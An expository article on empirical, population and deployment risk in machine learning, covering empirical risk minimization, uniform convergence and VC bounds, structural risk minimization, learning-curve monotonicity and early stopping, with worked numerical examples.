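# Empirical training risk and population risk on the deployment distribution

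## Three risks: on the sample, on the population and in deployment

A model's *risk* is its average loss over some range of cases, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Risk therefore depends on which cases are included. Suppose a hospital trains a model to find tumours in scans. The model's empirical risk is its average loss on the scans in the training sample. Its population risk is its average loss on further patients of the same hospital. If a second hospital with different machines and patients adopts the model, the model's deployment risk is its average loss there.

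The three risks can differ widely for the same model. Standard training lowers the risk on the sample, which is the only one of the three that anyone can compute exactly, but the people who train the model mostly care about the other two. Since the 1970s, researchers in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from samples, have investigated when a low risk on the sample is a reason to expect a low risk elsewhere.

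### Loss and the three averages

A model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a prediction $f(x)$. The right answer, or label, is $y$. A *loss* $\ell(f(x), y)$ is a number that measures how bad the prediction is on one example. The simplest is the zero–one loss, which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. When the label is a quantity, the usual loss is the squared difference between $f(x)$ and $y$. Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and train on the negative natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0.

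Given a training sample $S$ of $n$ examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, the **empirical risk**, or training loss, is the average

$$\hat R_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

To speak about cases outside the sample, theorists assume a *training distribution* $P$, a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels, and they assume *independent sampling*: each training example is a separate draw from $P$, unaffected by the other draws. Sutherland (2025), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, a set of university lecture notes, remarks that this is definitely not always true, though almost all analysis starts from it. The **population risk** is the expected loss on a fresh draw from $P$:

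$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

Textbooks also call the population risk the true error, the generalization error or simply the risk. Nobody can evaluate it directly, because $P$ is unknown. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik (1991) states the goal of learning as minimizing the population risk, but because the training set is the only information available about $P$, he minimizes the empirical risk instead. This procedure is called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM) and consists of choosing, from a given class of models, the one with the lowest empirical risk.

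Even under independent sampling, empirical risk can be a misleading substitute for population risk. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of a newcomer to an island who learns to judge papayas by tasting a few. If 70% of the island's papayas are tasty, there is still a small chance that every one in the sample is bad. The newcomer may then conclude that no papaya is tasty, and be wrong about 70% of them.

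The third average needs another distribution. Write $Q$ for the *deployment distribution*, the distribution of the cases that the model meets in use. The **deployment risk** is

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

Classical theory mostly assumes $Q = P$, as *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes before dropping the assumption. In its model, the training data mix crisis periods with other periods in a fixed proportion, but the next period is a crisis with a different probability. This mismatch alone adds to the deployment risk. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives more everyday examples, such as a vision system used with a new camera and in a new climate, and a language model used with new laws, tools and styles of prompt.

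Each of the three risks is an average loss, and they differ only in the distribution they average over. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that the empirical risk is itself an expected loss, under the distribution that gives each of the $n$ training examples probability $1/n$. Because all three are averages, any of them can be low even when some losses are very high. *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (Holland and Tanabe, 2023) lists cases in which a model with the best possible average still does badly by a small group of people, or fails in a rare catastrophe.

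### The two gaps

The *generalization gap* of a model is its population risk minus its empirical risk. The *shift gap* is its deployment risk minus its population risk. Hence, for any model whatever,

$$R_Q(f) = \hat R_S(f) + \underbrace{\big[R_P(f) - \hat R_S(f)\big]}_{\text{generalization gap}} + \underbrace{\big[R_Q(f) - R_P(f)\big]}_{\text{shift gap}}.$$

The identity holds because the terms cancel, whatever the source of the data and however the model was trained. Either gap can be negative, and separating them is useful because they have different causes.

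The generalization gap comes from using a finite sample twice, once to choose the model and once to score it. If someone fixes $f$ before looking at the data, the empirical risk is an ordinary sample average whose expected value is the population risk. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, stress that this reasoning fails when the model depends on the sample, as every trained model does. Sutherland illustrates the gap by fitting polynomials to noisy points around a cubic curve. The best cubic has a mean squared error of 0.23 on the training points and 0.34 on test points, while the best polynomial of degree 14 has errors of 0.00 and 778,473. Theorists can bound the gap for suitably restricted classes of models, and these bounds shrink as the sample grows.

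More data from $P$ may not reduce the shift gap, as another of Sutherland's examples shows. Suppose the inputs include a person's height in both metres and inches. One linear model uses the metres, and another uses the inches and converts. The two give identical predictions on $P$, so no sample from $P$, however large, can distinguish between them. To extend the example, suppose the form used after deployment leaves the inches field at zero. The first model still works, but the second is useless. Zhao observes that without some assumption relating $Q$ to $P$, a model can be perfect on the whole training distribution and make arbitrary predictions on later cases.

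### How training uses the sample

Most modern models learn by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). The model has adjustable numbers, its parameters $w$. At each step the program takes one training example $z_t$, or a small batch of them, computes the direction in which a change of the parameters would raise the loss on it fastest, and moves a little way in the opposite direction:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t \nabla_w \ell(w_t, z_t),$$

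where $\ell(w, z)$ is the loss on example $z$ of the model with parameters $w$, and $\alpha_t$ sets the length of the step. One run through the whole sample is an *epoch*, or pass. With 50,000 examples and batches of 100, an epoch takes 500 steps, and a training run may last for many epochs or for less than one.

A model *interpolates* its sample if it fits every training example exactly, including any with wrong or random labels. To test such a model on examples it hasn't fitted, practitioners keep some out of the gradient updates. The average loss on this *held-out set* estimates the population risk on $P$ only, and the estimate is unbiased as long as nobody has used the set to choose the model. The *Environment and Distribution Shift* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning traces many failed deployments to models that had excellent test scores until the distribution changed.

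A model's *excess risk* is its population risk minus the lowest population risk attainable, either by models in a given class or by any predictor. When labels are partly random, even the best possible predictor has a population risk above zero.

### A million ID numbers

An invented example shows how far the three risks can differ. The inputs are ID numbers from one to a million, all equally likely. Each time an ID is drawn, its label is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, regardless of the ID or any earlier draws, so the same ID can appear with different labels. The loss is zero–one. Suppose a sample of 100 examples has 70 with label 1 and 30 with label 0, and no ID occurs twice (the chance of a repeat is only about half a percent).

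Rule A stores the sample. It outputs the stored label for an ID in the sample and 0 for any other ID. Rule B always outputs 1.

A makes no errors on the sample, and B makes 30. On a fresh draw from $P$, the ID is almost certainly one of the 999,900 that A has not stored, so A outputs 0 and is wrong with probability 0.7. (The exact figure is 0.69997, because A outputs 1 for 70 of the IDs.) B is wrong with probability 0.3, which is the lowest possible risk because 1 is the more likely label for every ID. The highest possible risk is 0.7, which comes from always outputting 0. A's population risk is therefore nearly the worst possible despite its perfect score on the sample, and its excess risk is about 0.4.

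When the rules go into use, the IDs are as before, but the label is now 1 with probability only 0.4. A, which nearly always outputs 0, errs about 40% of the time, and B errs 60% of the time.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk | 0 | 0.3 |
| Generalization gap | +0.7 | 0 |
| Population risk | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Shift gap | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Deployment risk | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A has lower risk than B on the sample and in deployment, but higher risk on the population. A careful designer would have chosen B. On a held-out set of another 100 draws from $P$, A would make about 70 errors and B about 30, with a standard deviation of fewer than five errors in each count, so the test would almost always favor B, even though B does worse in deployment. Training doesn't explain A's advantage in deployment, since an untrained rule that outputs 0 for every ID does just as well.

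Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the same kind of memorizing rule as Rule A in their earlier papaya example, where the labels depend on the input and contain no noise. The inputs are distributed uniformly over a square of area 2, and the label is 1 inside an inner square of area 1. The memorizing rule has an empirical risk of 0 and a population risk of 1/2. They note that the rule is less artificial than it looks, because a thresholded polynomial can represent it.

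Memorization alone does not explain A's population risk. Consider a rule that repeats the stored labels exactly as A does but outputs 1 for every other ID. Its empirical risk is also 0, but its population risk is about 0.3, slightly above B's. The two memorizing rules differ only on IDs outside the sample, which do not contribute to the empirical risk. If the model class contains both rules, ERM can return either, so the population risk depends on how the tie is broken.

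In the example, the probability of the label given the input changes, which Zhao calls concept shift. If only the frequencies of the IDs had changed, neither rule's risk would have changed noticeably.

### Which risk is the objective?

The designers of a model would usually say they are training it for low loss on new cases. Vapnik frames the problem this way, and Holland and Tanabe describe a small expected loss on test data as the ultimate goal in the great majority of statistical learning problems. Designers with actual users in mind would presumably go further and name the deployment risk. But the training program contains neither $P$ nor $Q$. It computes losses on examples from the sample, and under SGD only on a few of them at a time, so it may never compute even the full empirical risk.

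Some textbooks deal with this by giving optimization and learning different goals. Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* says that optimization aims to reduce training error, while deep learning aims to reduce error on new data. It plots two curves to show that these goals can conflict. The population risk of a model with a single parameter $x$ is $x\cos(\pi x)$, and the empirical risk is the same curve with a ripple, $0.2\cos(5\pi x)$, added to it. The empirical risk is lowest near $x = 1.0$ and the population risk near $x = 1.1$. Minimizing the empirical risk exactly therefore leaves the population risk above its minimum, though only by about 0.03 in this example.

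Neither the designer's intention nor the text of the program determines which quantity falls during a training run. The search that produced the polynomial of degree 14 reduced the training error to zero but raised the error on new points into the hundreds of thousands. By contrast, Hardt and Recht describe a form of SGD that provably reaches a low population risk although nobody computes the empirical risk. The designer's aim, the quantity computed and the quantity that falls may therefore all differ, which leaves open which of the three risks, if any, is the objective of training.

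## Empirical risk minimization and its guarantees, 1971 to the 1990s

In the theory that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed from the 1960s, the goal of learning is to minimize population risk, and minimizing empirical risk is a means to it. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), which Vapnik calls an induction principle, relies on the assumption that the model with the lowest empirical risk has a population risk close to the lowest in the class. This assumption can be false, but in 1971 they published conditions under which it holds for classification.

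### Why a guarantee for one model is not enough

Take a loss between 0 and 1, and fix a model $f$ before drawing the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a version of the law of large numbers for finite samples, then gives

$$\Pr\big(|\hat R_S(f) - R_P(f)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 10,000 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.0136$, the right-hand side is 5%. So for a model fixed in advance, the empirical risk is within 0.0136 of the population risk with 95% confidence.

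Training violates the condition that the model be chosen in advance. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, unrelated to the inputs, so that every model has a population risk of exactly 1/2. Suppose also that the class has 1,000 models whose predictions are like independent coin flips. Each makes about 5,000 errors on the 10,000 examples, with a standard deviation of 50. The best of the thousand typically makes about 4,840, so ERM returns a model with an empirical risk of 0.484 and a gap of 0.016. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each model separately, but ERM selects the model with the lowest empirical risk, and in about 96% of samples that model's gap exceeds 0.0136.

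The expected generalization gap of ERM, population risk minus empirical risk, is never negative. Müller, Luo and Barber (2025) give the argument for this in *Are all models wrong?* The expected value of a minimum is at most the minimum of the expected values, so the lowest empirical risk in a class is, on average, no higher than the lowest population risk in it, and the model ERM selects has a population risk at least that high.

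### Uniform convergence

The repair is to ask for a guarantee that covers every model in the class $\mathcal F$ at once. *Uniform convergence* means that the largest gap in the class,

$$\sup_{f \in \mathcal F} |R_P(f) - \hat R_S(f)|,$$

goes to zero in probability as the sample grows. If the largest gap is small, the gap of the chosen model is small too, however the sample influenced the choice.

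For a class of $M$ models, the proof needs only Hoeffding's inequality and the *union bound*, which is the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Adding up $M$ copies of Hoeffding's bound gives

$$\Pr\big(\text{some } f \in \mathcal F \text{ has a gap above } \varepsilon\big) \le 2M e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$, we find that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every gap is at most

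$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 models, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, $\ln(2 \times 1{,}000/0.05)$ is about 10.6. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives a bound of about 0.023. With 95% confidence, all thousand gaps are below this bound, and the coin-flip winner's 0.016 is too. The number of models matters little because it enters through a logarithm. A million models would raise the bound only to 0.030. The number of examples matters more. With 100 examples, the bound for 1,000 models is 0.23.

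It remains to connect this to the population risk of the model that ERM returns. Let $\hat f$ be that model and $f^*$ the one with the lowest population risk in the class. Sutherland adds and subtracts the two empirical risks and uses the fact that $\hat R_S(\hat f) \le \hat R_S(f^*)$ to get

$$R_P(\hat f) - R_P(f^*) \le \big[R_P(\hat f) - \hat R_S(\hat f)\big] + \big[\hat R_S(f^*) - R_P(f^*)\big].$$

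In the example, each bracket is at most 0.023, so the population risk of ERM's choice is within 0.046 of the best in the class. This kind of bound justifies minimizing training risk in order to lower population risk. It holds for any $P$, provided the training examples are drawn independently from $P$. However, it only compares ERM's choice with the best model in the class, and in the coin-flip example all the models have the same population risk.

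### VC dimension

The union bound gives no guarantee for an infinite class, and most classes that people use are infinite, such as the set of straight lines that divide a plane in two. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore counted labelings instead of models. Two classifiers that give the same labels to every point of a sample have the same empirical risk on it, and a class can label $n$ points in at most $2^n$ ways, often far fewer. For example, there are infinitely many rules that output 1 above some threshold on a line and 0 below it, but they can label $n$ points in only $n + 1$ ways.

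Population risk also depends on points outside the sample, so the proof introduces a hypothetical second sample of the same size. If a model's empirical risk is far from its population risk, it is probably also far from the model's average loss on the second sample, so counting the labelings of $2n$ points is enough.

A class *shatters* a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and its *VC dimension* $h$ is the size of the largest set it shatters. Threshold rules have VC dimension 1 because, given two points, no threshold rule labels the left one 1 and the right one 0. Lines in the plane can shatter three points but never four, and linear rules on $d$ inputs have VC dimension $d + 1$. The class of all rules on the million ID numbers in the earlier example has VC dimension one million.

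Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, describes a sharp dichotomy. Either a class can produce all $2^n$ labelings of some $n$ points for every $n$, or the logarithm of the number of labelings is at most $h(\ln(n/h) + 1)$ once $n$ exceeds $h$. In the second case the logarithm grows much more slowly than $n$, and Vapnik obtains a bound that holds for all models in the class simultaneously with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

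$$R_P(f) < \hat R_S(f) + \sqrt{\frac{h\,(\ln(2n/h) + 1) - \ln\delta}{n}}.$$

The term with $h$ replaces the logarithm of the number of models in the bound for a finite class. A finite VC dimension is also necessary for ERM to be *consistent* for every distribution, meaning that its population risk converges to the lowest in the class as the sample grows. Vapnik concludes from a more general theorem that any analysis of ERM's consistency must be a worst-case analysis, because consistency depends on whether the gap vanishes for the worst function in the class.

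VC dimension can be much smaller than the number of parameters. If the points lie in a sphere of radius $R$ and a linear rule must separate them with a margin $\Delta$, the VC dimension depends on $R^2/\Delta^2$ and may be far below the number of inputs. Support vector machines, a successful family of classifiers in the 1990s, use this to control capacity by making the margin as wide as possible. They do so even for a polynomial of degree four or five on 200 inputs, which is a linear rule in a space of about a billion dimensions.

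### Structural risk minimization

When the sample is small relative to $h$, a low empirical risk guarantees little. Vapnik addresses this with *structural risk minimization* (SRM). The designer arranges the models in nested classes of increasing VC dimension, finds the empirical risk minimizer in each, and picks the class with the lowest guaranteed risk, which is the empirical risk plus the square-root term above. Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues describe this in *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition* as tuning a classifier's capacity to the amount of training data.

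To illustrate the tuning, suppose the best models in three nested classes have training errors of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.05, and assume for simplicity that these errors stay the same as the sample grows. Vapnik's formula then gives these bounds on population risk at 95% confidence.

| VC dimension | Training error | Bound with 10,000 examples | Bound with 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
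| 100 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.14 |

With 10,000 examples SRM chooses the smallest class, which has the highest training error. With a million it chooses the largest.

The bounds are loose. Vapnik calls a sample small when it has fewer than 20 examples per unit of VC dimension, but even at a ratio of 20, the term added to the training error is about 0.48, nearly the error rate of random guessing. The formula is therefore more useful for ranking function classes than for predicting errors. For networks whose VC dimension is as large as the sample, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

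For neural networks, Vapnik suggests building the nested classes by adding hidden units, loosening the limits on the size of the weights, or smoothing the inputs less. The second corresponds to weight decay, the common practice of adding a penalty on large weights to the training loss. He reports results on postal digits, with 9,709 training and 2,007 test images. A network trained by plain ERM had a test error of 5.1%. The same architecture reached 4.1% with a form of weight decay and 3.95% with smoothing, and a local version of SRM reached 3.3%. The error rate for people was about 2.5%. The drop from 5.1% to 3.3% amounts to about 36 test images, but the difference between 4.1% and 3.95% is only three.

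Structural risk minimization (SRM) explicitly treats low empirical risk as a means to low population risk. The program no longer minimizes empirical risk alone, because its designer has reason to think that doing so would not produce a low population risk.

### Three sources of excess risk

Vapnik's analysis assumes that the program finds the exact minimizer. In 2007 Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, dropped this assumption. Let $f_{\text{best}}$ be the best possible predictor, $f^*$ the best in the class, $\hat f$ the empirical risk minimizer and $\tilde f$ the model that the program returns when it stops with an empirical risk within $\rho$ of the minimum. The expected excess risk then splits into three parts:

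$$\mathbb E\big[R_P(\tilde f) - R_P(f_{\text{best}})\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb E\big[R_P(f^*) - R_P(f_{\text{best}})\big]}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E\big[R_P(\hat f) - R_P(f^*)\big]}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E\big[R_P(\tilde f) - R_P(\hat f)\big]}_{\text{optimization error}}.$$

Approximation error comes from the limits of the class, estimation error from minimizing over a sample instead of the population, and optimization error from stopping early. A larger class usually reduces approximation error and increases estimation error. Sutherland's degree-14 polynomial had a very large estimation error but no approximation error, because its class contained the true cubic curve.

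For models with $d$ parameters that enter linearly, a simple form of Bottou and Bousquet's bound on the last two parts together is a constant times $\rho + \sqrt{d/n}$. With 100 parameters and 10,000 examples, the square root is 0.1. Reducing $\rho$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the sum only from 0.11 to about 0.10, so nearly all the extra computation is wasted. Because the empirical risk only approximates the population risk, there is little point in minimizing it to a tolerance much smaller than the approximation error.

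The computing time saved can be used to process more data. Full gradient descent computes the gradient over all $n$ examples at every step, while SGD uses one. To reduce $\rho$ tenfold, gradient descent needs a fixed number of further passes, while SGD needs about ten times as many steps. SGD is therefore a poor optimizer, but the number of steps it needs does not depend on $n$. Bottou and Bousquet find that stochastic methods reach a given excess risk soonest when computing time is the limiting factor. Their comparison is between upper bounds, for convex losses and a fixed class. When data is scarce and computing time is not, the argument about computing time no longer applies, although the optimization error is a difference between population risks and could be negative.

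The split is hard to measure in practice. A held-out set can be used to estimate the trained model's population risk, but not how much better another model in the class would be. Müller and colleagues prove that the data are sometimes insufficient to determine this. Suppose a method uses $n$ training examples to compute a lower bound on the best population risk in the class, and the bound is valid with 95% confidence for every distribution. If the class can interpolate $N$ examples, the method can return a bound above zero with probability at most $0.05 + n^2/(2N)$. With 10,000 training examples and a class that can interpolate a billion, that probability is at most 10%. A method that ignores the data can achieve 5%.

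### Learnable problems on which ERM fails

In classification, a problem is learnable for every distribution exactly when uniform convergence holds, and then ERM learns it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) showed in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* that this equivalence fails in *stochastic convex optimization*. In that setting, a model is a vector of bounded length, and the loss on each example is a convex function of the vector with bounded slope.

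In their example, each training example switches each coordinate on or off with probability 1/2, and the loss of a vector is its length counting only the coordinates that are on. The zero vector always has a loss of 0. But if there are at least $2^n$ coordinates for $n$ training examples (1,024 for ten), then with probability above 0.63 some coordinate is off in every training example. A vector of length 1 along that coordinate has an empirical risk of 0 and a population risk of 1/2.

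Here the zero vector is also an empirical risk minimizer, so ERM would succeed with a better tie-breaking rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rule out this fix by adding a small term that pulls every coordinate towards 1. With infinitely many coordinates, the empirical minimizer is then unique, and its population risk is at least 1/2 at every sample size, while the zero vector's is at most 0.01.

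The problem is nevertheless learnable. Adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ on the length of the vector $w$, with $\lambda$ shrinking in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, makes the excess risk shrink at the same rate. Uniform convergence still fails, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain the result by *stability*. Replacing one training example changes the loss of the penalized solution on any case by at most a constant divided by $\lambda n$. Because the solution depends so little on each example, it cannot fit its own sample much better than a fresh one.

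Feldman's *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2016) reduced the number of dimensions needed for a counterexample from $2^n$ to a multiple of the sample size $n$. With $d$ dimensions and at most $d/6$ examples, there is a problem on which, more than half the time, some empirical risk minimizer has an excess risk of at least 1/4. Other methods need a number of examples that does not depend on $d$. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff's *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2023) proved a nearly matching upper bound of about $d/\epsilon + 1/\epsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, for every minimizer to reach an excess risk of at most $\epsilon$.

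Feldman's problem had good minimizers as well as bad ones. In *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Burla and Livni (2026) constructed a problem in $6n$ dimensions where, with probability at least 1/2, the unique minimizer has an excess risk that does not shrink as $n$ grows. The same is true of every model with an empirical risk within about $n^{-3/2}$ of the minimum, so gradient descent also fails if it runs long enough. SGD and penalized ERM, neither of which fully minimizes the training loss, succeed on every problem of this kind. These are worst-case constructions, and they do not show that ERM fails on typical convex problems.

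### Whether more data always helps

The bounds above shrink as $n$ grows, but *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (2020) points out that expected population risk need not fall with every added example, since it can rise while staying below a shrinking bound. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, call a learner *monotonic* if one more example never raises its expected risk, averaged over training samples. They proved that ERM with linear models can violate this for the squared, absolute and hinge losses, even at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

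One of their test cases has only two kinds of example, both with label 1. The input is 1 for kind $a$ and 0.1 for kind $b$, and $a$ has probability 1 in 10,000. The model predicts $wx$ and is trained on squared loss. A sample without $a$ gives $w = 10$, which is almost the best value. If a single $a$ turns up among 98 examples of $b$, its larger input gives it so much weight that $w$ drops to about 5.5, and the model does badly on $b$, which is nearly every case. Larger samples are more likely to contain an $a$, and at first they have too few $b$'s to offset it. The expected risk therefore rises from 0.0082 after one example to 0.0101 after 99, while the best this model can attain is 0.0080.

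The model has only one parameter, so excess capacity does not explain the rise in risk, and training and evaluation use the same loss. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) notes that the risk eventually recovers under squared loss, and that penalties on the model can make the rise worse. A risk that never rises with more data does not imply that a rule learns well. If every input has one fixed label, a rule that memorizes its examples never gets worse as it sees more of them, even if it has to see almost every input before its risk is low.

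In Loog and colleagues' example, no value of $w$ predicts both kinds correctly. This left open whether ERM is monotonic when the class contains the true distribution. In December 2025, Sellke and Yin's *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* proved that it is in several standard cases of maximum likelihood, which is ERM with the negative log-probability as the loss. For normal distributions in any dimension with unknown covariance, whether or not the mean is known, and for gamma distributions with unknown scale, the expected excess risk falls with each additional example once it is finite, and by a smaller amount each time. For a one-dimensional normal distribution with known mean and unknown variance, their formula gives an excess risk of 0.816 with three examples, 0.365 with four and 0.227 with five. Loog and colleagues had shown that fitting the variance in the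 same way can be non-monotonic if the data are not normal.

Variants of OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 Pro derived all the results in Sellke and Yin's paper. An unreleased prototype was given the one-dimensional question and returned a proof for any number of dimensions. The public version later proved the same theorem on its first attempt, without seeing that proof, and reached the other core results after three short follow-up questions. Sellke and Yin supplied no proof strategies, but they asked for generalizations, checked the proofs, edited the text and wrote the introduction. They report fixing only one mathematical mistake, a reversed inequality that did not affect the rest of the argument.

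## Early stopping and the held-out set, 1990s to today

Structural risk minimization restricts the class of models. People who trained neural networks mostly left the class alone and stopped training early, which takes less computation. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) traces the idea to 1989 for neural networks and to 1974 in applied mathematics, where Strand used it on linear equations whose solutions are very sensitive to noise.

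### The procedure

During training, the loss on the training sample usually keeps falling, while the loss on fresh examples often falls at first and then rises. *Early stopping* means ending the run near the turning point. To find that point, practitioners measure the loss on a held-out set, called a validation set when used this way. In the basic recipe from Prechelt's *Early Stopping*, they hold out a third of the training data, train on the rest, and check the validation loss after every fifth epoch or so. They stop as soon as the loss is higher than at the previous check, and return the *checkpoint* (the saved copy of the parameters) from that earlier check.

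Real validation curves are bumpier than this recipe assumes. One of Prechelt's, from a small network, has 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400. The lowest is at epoch 205, but stopping just after the first deep one, at epoch 45, would have given a validation loss only about 1% higher and saved most of the training time.

The designer therefore must choose how many bad checks to tolerate, a number now called the *patience*. Prechelt compared 14 stopping rules over 1,296 training runs on 12 problems. Waiting for eight successive rises in validation loss instead of two took about four times as long and lowered the test error by about 3.5%. Under every rule, the program returned the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which was usually not the last one.

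The size of the held-out set is another compromise, because a larger set gives a more precise estimate of the error rate but leaves fewer examples to train on. If a model's error rate is 10%, the estimate from 1,000 held-out examples has a standard error of about one percentage point, and 10,000 examples reduce this to 0.3. Prechelt's remedy is to find a reasonable stopping time first and then retrain from scratch on all the data. Amari, Murata and colleagues worked out the best ratio for the split in a statistical theory of overtraining. They found that with very large samples early stopping gains little, even if the ideal stopping time is known. Their theory assumes that the network can represent the true distribution.

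Many developers now let the run finish and choose a checkpoint afterwards. *HelpSteer3* (2025) fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B and held out 5% of each dataset. The model that writes feedback trained for 1,858 steps, with a checkpoint every 200 steps, and did best on the validation set at step 1,400. The model that edits answers did best at its last step. A model that scores edits had its lowest validation loss at step 80 of 94.

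### Why stopping early can help

Least squares shows the mechanism exactly. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the $n$ training inputs, let $y$ be the vector of labels, and train a linear model with parameters $w$ by gradient descent on $\frac{1}{2n}\|y - Xw\|^2$. With a constant step length $\eta$ and a start at $w_0 = 0$, each step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n} X^\top (y - Xw_t).$$

The eigenvectors of $X^\top X/n$ are perpendicular directions in the space of inputs, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ of each is the mean square of the inputs along it. Let $c$ be the coordinate of the least-squares solution along one of these directions, and $c_t$ the coordinate of $w_t$. The update then becomes

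$$c_{t+1} = c_t + \eta\lambda\,(c - c_t).$$

Each step covers a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the remaining distance, so after $t$ steps the model has fitted a fraction $1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^t$ of $c$. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\mu\|w\|^2$ to the mean squared error, fits a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda + \mu)$. The two methods behave similarly when $\mu = 1/(\eta t)$. For $\eta = 0.1$ and $t = 50$, this gives $\mu = 0.2$.

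| | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction fitted after 50 steps | 99.5% | 4.9% |
| Fraction fitted by ridge regression, $\mu = 0.2$ | 83.3% | 4.8% |
| Fraction fitted after 5,000 steps | 100% | 99.3% |

The effect of early stopping on population risk depends on how much signal and noise each direction contains. If the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the least-squares coordinate has variance $\sigma^2/(n\lambda)$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and 100 examples, that is 0.01 in the strong direction ($\lambda = 1$) and 1 in the weak one ($\lambda = 0.01$). If the true coordinate is 0.5 in both directions and fresh inputs have the same eigenvalues, the full least-squares fit has an expected excess risk of 0.020, half from each direction. Stopping after 50 steps leaves the strong direction's share almost unchanged but cuts the weak direction's from 0.010 to 0.002, for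 a total of 0.012. The stopped model misses nearly all the signal in the weak direction, but it also avoids the noise, which was larger.

If the true weak coordinate were 3 instead of 0.5, stopping after 50 steps would raise the excess risk to 0.091. Stopping early therefore means assuming that the directions in which the inputs vary little contain little signal.

Ali and colleagues made the comparison with ridge regression precise for infinitely small steps, where only the total training time $\tau = \eta t$ matters. At every $\tau$, the expected squared distance between the estimated and true parameters is at most 1.69 times its value for ridge regression with penalty $1/\tau$, whatever the inputs. For predictions on fresh inputs, they proved the same bound only on average over true parameter vectors pointing in all directions, and they do not know whether it holds for each vector. When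 both methods are tuned optimally, the ratio of these average risks is between 1 and 1.22. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 parameters, the ratio for the distance between parameters was 1.004.

They also showed that after each step, the gradient descent solution is the exact minimizer of the mean squared error plus a quadratic penalty. The penalty's weight in a direction of eigenvalue $\lambda$ is

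$$\frac{\lambda}{(1-\eta\lambda)^{-t} - 1}.$$

After 50 steps in the example, this weight is 0.005 in the strong direction and 0.195 in the weak one. Both shrink towards zero as training continues.

Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007), in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, explain early stopping by comparing two runs of gradient descent. Both start from zero and search a space of functions that can include nonlinear ones. The sample path, which is the actual training run, follows the gradient of the empirical risk. It often converges to a function that fits the sample exactly and has large errors elsewhere. The population path follows the gradient of the population risk, which nobody can compute, and converges to the best predictor. The trained model's distance from the best predictor is at most the gap between the two paths plus the population path's distance from the best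 predictor. With more steps, the bound on the gap grows and the population path's distance shrinks, so the best time to stop is after an intermediate number of steps.

Yao and colleagues use a constant step size and stop after $n^{1/(2r+2)}$ steps, where $r$ measures the smoothness of the best predictor. For $r = 1$ this is 10 steps with 10,000 examples and 32 with a million, and the bound on excess risk shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The guarantee keeps improving for smoother predictors, whereas the guarantee for ridge regression stops improving beyond a certain smoothness. The rates are not the best possible, and the rule requires $r$, which is unknown in practice. *Early Stopping and Non-Parametric Regression* gives a rule that needs neither $r$ nor a held-out set and attains the best possible rates for several classes of functions.

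### What early stopping minimizes

Early stopping computes gradients from the training sample alone and uses the held-out set to choose a checkpoint. This choice is a form of empirical risk minimization, with the checkpoints as the class of models and the held-out set as the sample, so the union bound for finite classes applies. With 100 checkpoints, 10,000 held-out examples and a loss between 0 and 1, all 100 estimates are within 0.020 of the population risks with 95% confidence, so the chosen checkpoint's population risk is within 0.041 of the lowest among them. The bound holds because the held-out examples determined only where the run ended and did not influence the parameters of any checkpoint.

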